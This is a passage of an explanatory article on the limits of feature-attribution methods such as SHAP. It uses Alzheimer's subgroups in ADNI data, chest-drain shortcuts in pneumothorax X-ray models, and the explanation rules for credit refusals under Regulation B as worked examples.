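| 0 | 2 | 2 | The output falls |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | The output stays the same |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | The output rises steeply |

All four models are possible because a flexible model can behave differently near 5 than near 0. A positive attribution therefore does not mean that increasing the feature increases the output, and a zero attribution does not mean that the feature has no effect.

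Bilodeau and colleagues describe the user's task as a test between two possible behaviours, such as an output that rises with the feature and one that falls. The test's *sensitivity* is the probability that it reports the second behaviour when the model has it, and its *specificity* is the probability that it does not report the second when the model has the first. Both refer to the least favourable model. For any test that uses only the attribution,

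$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss does equally well, with 0.5 for each. The proof constructs a model for every combination of local behaviour and attribution, much as in the table. So two models can have the same attribution and behave differently near the sample, or have different attributions and behave identically there.

The theorem applies only to model families flexible enough to contain these examples, as neural networks usually are. It does not apply to linear models, where the attribution reveals the weight. It is also a worst-case result, so trained models might not have this problem. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They asked whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

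SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the sample, such as LIME or the gradient, sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. Integrated Gradients' results also depended on the starting point. Setting all features to their minimum generally worked better than setting them to zero, but a user could not have known this in advance from the data.

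Later papers have proposed ways around these limits. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual requirements are too strict. They show that any method that meets three common requirements, including completeness, must give roughly the gradient times the distance from the starting point, and that the error shrinks as the model becomes more linear. They keep only the requirement that the attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of the attributions for each model, and they build explanations from very simple models. In one version, a feature's attribution is the average output over all values of the other features. For exclusive-or, this would be 0.5 for each feature at all four inputs, so it would not even distinguish an output of 1 from an output of 0.

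*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives credit to groups of features rather than to single features, so it doesn't need to divide credit within a group. It proves that attributions to single features can fail even for simple functions with one group of correlated features, while attributions to groups can succeed. The method would not separate (1,0) from (0,1) in the exclusive-or example, since the pair of features would get the same credit for both.

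Neither paper overturns the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on many altered inputs. If a random alteration has a 10% chance of exposing an effect, 22 alterations have about a 90% chance of exposing it. The number of runs needed rises quickly with the number of features. In their example with ten features, a 90% chance requires roughly 20,000 runs.

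### Checking whether a group is real

The easiest check is to repeat the analysis, but each step has to be repeated separately. Rerunning the map or the clustering algorithm with new random settings shows whether the groups depend on those settings. Recalculating the SHAP values shows whether the groups depend on sampling noise. Retraining the model on a slightly different selection of samples shows whether they depend on which samples it was trained on. In the age example, reclustering the same tree would give the same clusters every time, and only retraining might reveal that the boundary at 70 moves.

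A group that disappears after retraining can still be real in the original model, but agreement between models matters more for claims about the data. Wang and colleagues found that when equally accurate models agreed in their explanations, those explanations were more likely to match the true relationships. Agreement in the models' predictions was less informative.

An analyst can check whether the groups reflect different rules by training a comparison model without interactions, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature. If this model's SHAP values form the same groups, an interaction isn't necessary to explain them. The groups may instead come from gaps in the data, as with the two clinics, or from thresholds.

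The comparison model only adds up separate contributions, so on exclusive-or it can classify at most three of the four inputs correctly. A full model that gets all four right must be using an interaction, even though clustering finds only one group for output 1.

Samples held out of both training and clustering can show whether a pattern extends beyond the samples in which it was found. The analyst fixes a rule for assigning samples to groups, applies it to the new samples and checks whether the same reasons appear. The new samples must include enough cases in which the suspected confounder does not match the label. Delzer and Bender's validation sets had only two pictures per minority group, so the accuracy for each of these groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Their larger test sets gave a much clearer result.

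None of these checks shows how many groups the method missed. To test for misses, researchers can plant a group with a known reason, for example by adding a watermark to some pictures and training the model on them. The planted group should be as small and subtle as the ones they hope to find, because a method that detects a watermark on 20% of the pictures may still miss one on 1% of them. Researchers can also run the same procedure without a planted group to see how often it reports a difference they didn't add.

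The most direct test is to change the feature that supposedly matters to one group and see whether only that group's predictions move. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this when they removed the copyright tag from a horse picture. The small examples show how to read the result:

| Rule | Change | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | Remove A | (1,0): output falls from 1 to 0 | (0,1): output stays at 1 |
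| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | Set *x*₁ to its average, 0 | (3,0): output falls from 3 to 0 | (0,3): output stays at 3 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | Add 1 to *x*₁ | (3,0): output rises to 4 | (0,3): output rises to 4 |
| Exclusive-or | Reverse the first feature | (1,0): output falls to 0 | (0,1): output falls to 0 |

Removing a feature shows whether the two predictions depend on different evidence, and both the linear model and the A-or-B rule pass this test. Adding the same amount to a feature in both samples shows whether the model responds to it in the same way, which reveals that the linear model applies a single rule to both. An overdetermined sample, such as (1,1) under A-or-B, needs a third test that removes both features together, because removing only one leaves the output unchanged.

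The analyst should also change a feature that the explanation rates as unimportant. If the predictions change as much as they did for an important feature, the model may be reacting to an unfamiliar input. Changing one feature without changing those correlated with it is likely to produce such an input. For example, a patient record with a normal memory score and a scan showing severe damage may resemble nothing in the training data. Comparing real patients who differ mainly in their memory scores avoids this problem, if the data contain enough of them.

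## What is lost when explanations are ignored?

A hospital that judges a diagnostic model only by its accuracy, and never computes attributions, might overlook different kinds of patient within one diagnosis, or a group of patients for whom the model fails. A bank that judges its lending model this way cannot tell a rejected applicant why it refused the loan.

### Subgroups of Alzheimer's patients

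Lin and Fukuyama looked for subgroups of this kind in the records of 2,422 people from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). Each record had 39 features, including test scores, brain measurements and genetic data. An XGBoost model classified each person as having normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease.

In the 2025 analysis, the SHAP values formed seven clusters, three of which belonged to Alzheimer's disease. Two of these had almost identical average predictions but differed in how much the interview-based dementia rating and the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) contributed to them.

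| Group | Average SHAP value of the dementia rating | Average SHAP value of the MMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.91 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 1.21 |

A list of predicted diagnoses would show no difference between these groups.

The groups were less distinct in the 2026 analysis, which used the same 2,422 records. With XGBoost, Lin and Fukuyama found two Alzheimer's clusters instead of the earlier three. The difference between the two groups' average SHAP values was 0.39 for the dementia rating and 0.53 for the MMSE, down from 1.34 and 0.99.

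The neural network showed a continuum instead of separate groups, but Lin and Fukuyama trained and tested it on only the 737 complete records, and its test set included just 33 people with Alzheimer's. The change of model or the change of sample could explain why the gaps between groups disappeared. Training XGBoost on the same 737 records would help show which. If its SHAP values still formed groups, the type of model would be the more likely cause.

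The 2026 paper also gives each test's contribution to the scores for the other classes. The predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between the classes' scores, so we can measure how strongly a test favours Alzheimer's disease over mild impairment by subtracting its contribution to the mild impairment score from its contribution to the Alzheimer's score.

| Group (2026) | Test | Towards Alzheimer's | Towards mild impairment | Difference |
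|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dementia rating | 0.58 | −0.19 | 0.77 |
| 1 | MMSE | 0.84 | −0.87 | 1.71 |
| 6 | Dementia rating | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| 6 | MMSE | 0.31 | −0.02 | 0.33 |

Lin and Fukuyama describe the dementia rating as more influential in group 6. This is true if we look only at the score for Alzheimer's, but the rating and the MMSE both do more to distinguish Alzheimer's from mild impairment in group 1 than in group 6. The model may therefore rely more on other features for its diagnoses in group 6, or it may be less certain of those diagnoses. These numbers do not fit well with the idea that each group has its own decisive test.

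### The tests helped to define the diagnoses

ADNI used both tests to decide which diagnosis its participants had. *Surgery Is Not Associated With Early Presentation of Alzheimer's Disease*, a study that uses ADNI data, lists the criteria:

| Diagnosis | MMSE score | Overall dementia rating |
|---|---|---|
| Normal cognition | 24 to 30 | 0 |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 24 to 30 | 0.5 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 20 to 26 | 0.5 or 1 |

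People with mild impairment also had to recall a story poorly after a delay. According to *Alzheimer's Disease Assessment Scale–Cognitive subscale variants in mild cognitive impairment*, people with mild Alzheimer's disease had to show memory impairment on this test too. The dementia rating, delayed recall and MMSE were three of the four most important features in Lin and Fukuyama's 2025 model. The model therefore probably learned, in part, ADNI's own definition of the diagnoses.

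That definition alone could produce two pathways. An MMSE score of 22 or a dementia rating of 1 is enough on its own to rule out both normal cognition and mild impairment. A model that learned these rules would base its predictions on the MMSE for some patients and the dementia rating for others, as in the A-or-B example. The groups would then reflect two ways of meeting the criteria rather than two forms of the disease.

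Under these criteria, someone with an MMSE score of 25 and a rating of 0.5 could have either mild impairment or Alzheimer's disease, so doctors need other evidence. The criteria are also those used to enroll ADNI's original participants, and may not account for every diagnosis in the data. Retraining the model without the tests that helped define the diagnoses could test for circularity. If brain scans and other measurements still produced the same groups, the definition alone could not explain the groups.

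### What a claim about treatment would need

Lin and Fukuyama only hypothesize that the groups may need different treatments. They did not compare how the groups fared later or how they responded to treatment. Before testing treatments, researchers would need to find the same groups in patients from another study. They could then check whether the groups decline at different rates, after accounting for how severe each patient's disease was at the start.

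Lin and Fukuyama make a similar unsupported inference about mild impairment in their 2025 paper. They found two clusters of people with this diagnosis, one close to the healthy people and the other close to those with Alzheimer's. They infer that the dementia rating is a good indicator of who is at risk of Alzheimer's disease, but the model predicted only each person's current diagnosis. ADNI collects data on the same people over time, so researchers could check who went on to develop the disease.

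Even if one group declined faster, both might benefit equally from the same treatment. Suppose that, without treatment, patients in group 1 lose 6 points a year on a memory test and those in group 2 lose 3. A drug reduces the losses to 4 points and 1 point. If *y* is the average change in score, the difference between the drug's effects in the two groups is

$$\Delta=(y_{1,\text{drug}}-y_{1,\text{none}})-(y_{2,\text{drug}}-y_{2,\text{none}})$$

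which is (−4 + 6) − (−1 + 3) = 0. The groups predict how fast patients decline, but they give a doctor no reason to prescribe the drug to one group rather than the other.

Estimating *Δ* reliably would take a randomized trial, with the rule for forming the groups fixed in advance. Ordinary medical records are less reliable because doctors may have chosen treatments partly based on the same test scores. The trial should also compare the SHAP groups with a simpler division, such as patients above and below a certain MMSE score. If the simpler division predicts the benefit equally well, doctors do not need the SHAP values.

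### Patients for whom a model fails

High overall accuracy can also conceal a group of patients for whom a model works badly. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this problem *hidden stratification* and describe how it happens when a class contains unlabelled subgroups (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2019).

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' best-known example is pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors usually treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. The researchers examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and found that many of the patients it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set so that the researchers could compare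 the network's performance on patients with and without them.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUROC | Share of positive predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 60% |

The overall AUROC was 0.87, in line with earlier published results. But 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so this figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The network did worse on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

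A model's detection rate at a hospital depends on the mix of treated and untreated patients. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases already treated with a drain and 50% of untreated ones. If 80% of the test cases are treated, the overall detection rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. In an emergency department where no patient has been treated yet, the rate would be 50%.

A model can also do badly on a subgroup without any confounder. In another of the study's examples, a network that detects hip fractures had an AUROC of 0.994 and found 98% of fractures overall, but only 90% of the subtle ones.

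The radiologist discovered the drain problem without using attributions. Once someone suspects a problem in a subgroup, measuring the model's accuracy on that subgroup is enough to reveal a failure, but not its cause. A network might do better on patients with drains because it recognises the drain, or because their pneumothoraces are larger and easier to see.

Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, reduced this uncertainty by comparing cases of similar size, the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces. They tested eight networks already trained on large image collections. When they trained only a final classifier on top of each network, two detected 97% and 96% of the cases with a chest tube, but all eight did no better than random guessing on cases without one. Training the whole network raised detection without a tube to 72% for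 one network and 59% for another.

Li and colleagues also trained the networks to outline the pneumothorax. They measured the overlap with the correct outline on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). For small pneumothoraces, the best model scored only 0.25 on images with a tube and 0.31 on images without one. The tube therefore helped the models detect a pneumothorax but not locate it, which suggests that the classifiers were relying on the tube. A more direct test would be to remove the tube from the images digitally, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the copyright tag.

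### Why the cause of a failure matters

A hospital that knows where a model fails but not why may choose the wrong remedy. Earlier research had found that pneumothorax models perform differently for men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) points out that in two public datasets, chest drains are more common in one sex than the other. In one of them, the performance gap was significant with the original mix of drains, but not when the researchers balanced the number of drains. Collecting more X-rays from the sex with worse results might therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

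*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that a gap between demographic groups may instead reflect a different mix of diseases, so it compares groups with the same mix. It also reports that a good average hid failures on particular diagnoses, so the problem persists in newer models that process both images and text.

Not every model depends heavily on drains. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. The AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in the 2019 study.

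This result may understate the model's reliance on drains. Pedersen and colleagues also had drain labels for X-rays without a pneumothorax. If they calculated the AUROC separately for all X-rays with drains, recognising a drain would not help to distinguish positive from negative cases, because both had one. Another network also produced many of the labels, and of five X-rays the researchers inspected, three labelled "no drain" showed one.

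### Reasons for refusing a loan

When a bank refuses credit to two people for different reasons, each person needs to know the reason for their own refusal. One may have to correct an error in a payment record, while the other may have to pay off debt.

In the United States, lenders have to give such reasons under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Section 1002.9(b)(2) requires the statement to be specific and to give the principal reasons. It is not enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach the required credit score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, sets out the details in its *Comment for 1002.9*:

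- The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out any principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

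The rules for lenders that combine a scoring system with human judgement resemble the idea of explanation pathways, because two applicants can receive the same refusal with reasons from different parts of the process. If an applicant fails at the scoring stage, the lender must give reasons that come from the score. If the applicant passes that stage but a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the score used the same factors.

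The CFPB also describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons from a credit score. One is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed. The other uses the average of all applicants. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and requires about 100 points:

| | Payment history | Existing debt | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
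| Applicant 1 | 15 | 35 | 25 | 75 |
| Applicant 2 | 40 | 10 | 25 | 75 |
| Average of those who just passed | 40 | 35 | 25 | 100 |

Applicants 1 and 2 have the same score, but one lost 25 points on payment history and the other lost 25 on debt. When a score is a simple sum like this, the SHAP value for each factor is exactly the applicant's points minus the average for the comparison group, here the people who just passed.

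The choice of comparison group can change the main reason. Say a third applicant has 22 points for payment history, 20 for debt and 33 for income, also 75 in total. Compared with applicants who just passed, this person is 18 points short on payment history and 15 short on debt. If the averages for all applicants are 30 for payment history and 36 for debt, the shortfalls are 8 and 16. The main reason is therefore payment history under the first comparison and debt under the second, and the regulation permits both methods.

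Scores that involve interactions are harder to explain, because no factor has a fixed number of points. Imagine a lender that refuses anyone with either high debt or missed payments. An applicant with both problems would have to fix both to get the loan. A notice naming both factors would be accurate, but the applicant might think that paying off the debt was enough. The regulation requires the lender to give reasons but not to explain how to get a different result. The lender would have to run the model on altered versions of the application to find out what would change the decision.

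### Recent changes to the rules

The CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance on these notices, but the requirement remains. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* page shows that on May 12, 2025 it withdrew a 2022 circular about credit decisions based on complex algorithms and a later one about sample forms. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the CFPB did not question the content of any of them in its withdrawal notice. The law firm Krieg DeVault writes that a lender cannot excuse a violation by saying its technology is too complicated to understand.

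The CFPB then amended Regulation B, with effect from July 21, 2026, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a Government Accountability Office report to Congress. None of the changes listed on the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page concerns the statement of reasons. However, lenders are no longer liable under the regulation for *disparate impact*, which occurs when a neutral-looking rule disproportionately harms a protected group. A cluster of refusals with this effect would no longer be enough on its own to establish a violation of the regulation.

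A Colorado law will add further duties from January 1, 2027. As Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, banks will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. They will also have to show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or account, and give them a way to correct errors. This would help the applicant whose payment record was wrong more than the one with too much debt.

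These duties concern individual applicants, so a lender can meet them using each applicant's attribution vector separately, without clustering. Clustering would help the lender or a regulator notice that many refusals had the same questionable reason.

### When explanations matter less

Some hidden subgroups matter little in practice. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied a network that classifies X-rays of bones and joints as normal or abnormal. Its AUROC was 0.91 overall but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. They think this gap is unlikely to matter to patients, since the condition is rarely a significant or unexpected finding. Poor labels may partly explain the gap, because only 60% of the X-rays with this condition were labeled "abnormal".

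Reasons also matter less when they wouldn't change what happens next. If every patient flagged by a screening model gets the same follow-up examination, a doctor may not need to know which feature caused the flag. The hospital still needs to know which patients the model misses. It can find out without attributions by measuring accuracy separately for every relevant group, but only if someone has thought of those groups and labelled them.

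### Clustering raw data or activations instead

Activations can be enough to find a subgroup. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax network's activations just before its output and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains were present in 17% of the X-rays in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. Someone who looked at a few X-rays from each would probably have noticed the drains without heatmaps.

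The same procedure failed on the bone X-rays. Degenerative disease made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error cluster, and the two clusters also had nearly equal shares of images with metal implants or other hardware. Even where the procedure works, it shows only that the activations vary with the subgroup, not that the network relies on the drain.

Raw data can reveal some failures that activations might hide. Networks learn to ignore variations that do not help with their task, such as image noise, even though these can cause errors. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) therefore clusters X-rays by their frequency profiles, which measure how much of an image is broad shapes and how much is fine detail or noise.

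They trained networks to detect three chest conditions on about 39,000 X-rays each and tested them on images from four collections. The AUROC varied more between the frequency clusters than between random groups matched for size and share of positive cases, in some comparisons almost twice as much. The networks often did much worse on unusual images that fitted no large cluster, though they sometimes did better. Because the comparison was with random groups, it doesn't show how many of these failures clustering the activations would have found.

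Clustering on SHAP values can also merge groups that are distinct in the raw data. In the ADNI records, people with normal cognition formed two groups according to how many copies they had of APOE e4, a gene variant associated with Alzheimer's disease. In the 2025 analysis, both groups fell into a single SHAP cluster because the gene contributed about equally to their predictions. The merger is correct for explaining why the model classed these people as healthy, but it would lose a distinction useful to researchers who want to know which healthy people might develop the disease later.

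With handwritten digits, the result depended on the model. Lin and Fukuyama's map of the raw pixels separated some digits, but 3, 5 and 8 overlapped, as did 4, 7 and 9. The SHAP values from XGBoost separated 8 from 3 and 5, and 7 from 4 and 9, but those from the convolutional network merged several digits that were fairly distinct in the raw pixels.

Clustering the raw data takes little compute and requires no model, so it makes sense to do that first, then run the same algorithm on the activations and attributions. If all three give the same groups, the attributions are needed only to explain the groups, not to find them. In Lin and Fukuyama's simulation, however, only the SHAP values revealed the two pathways.
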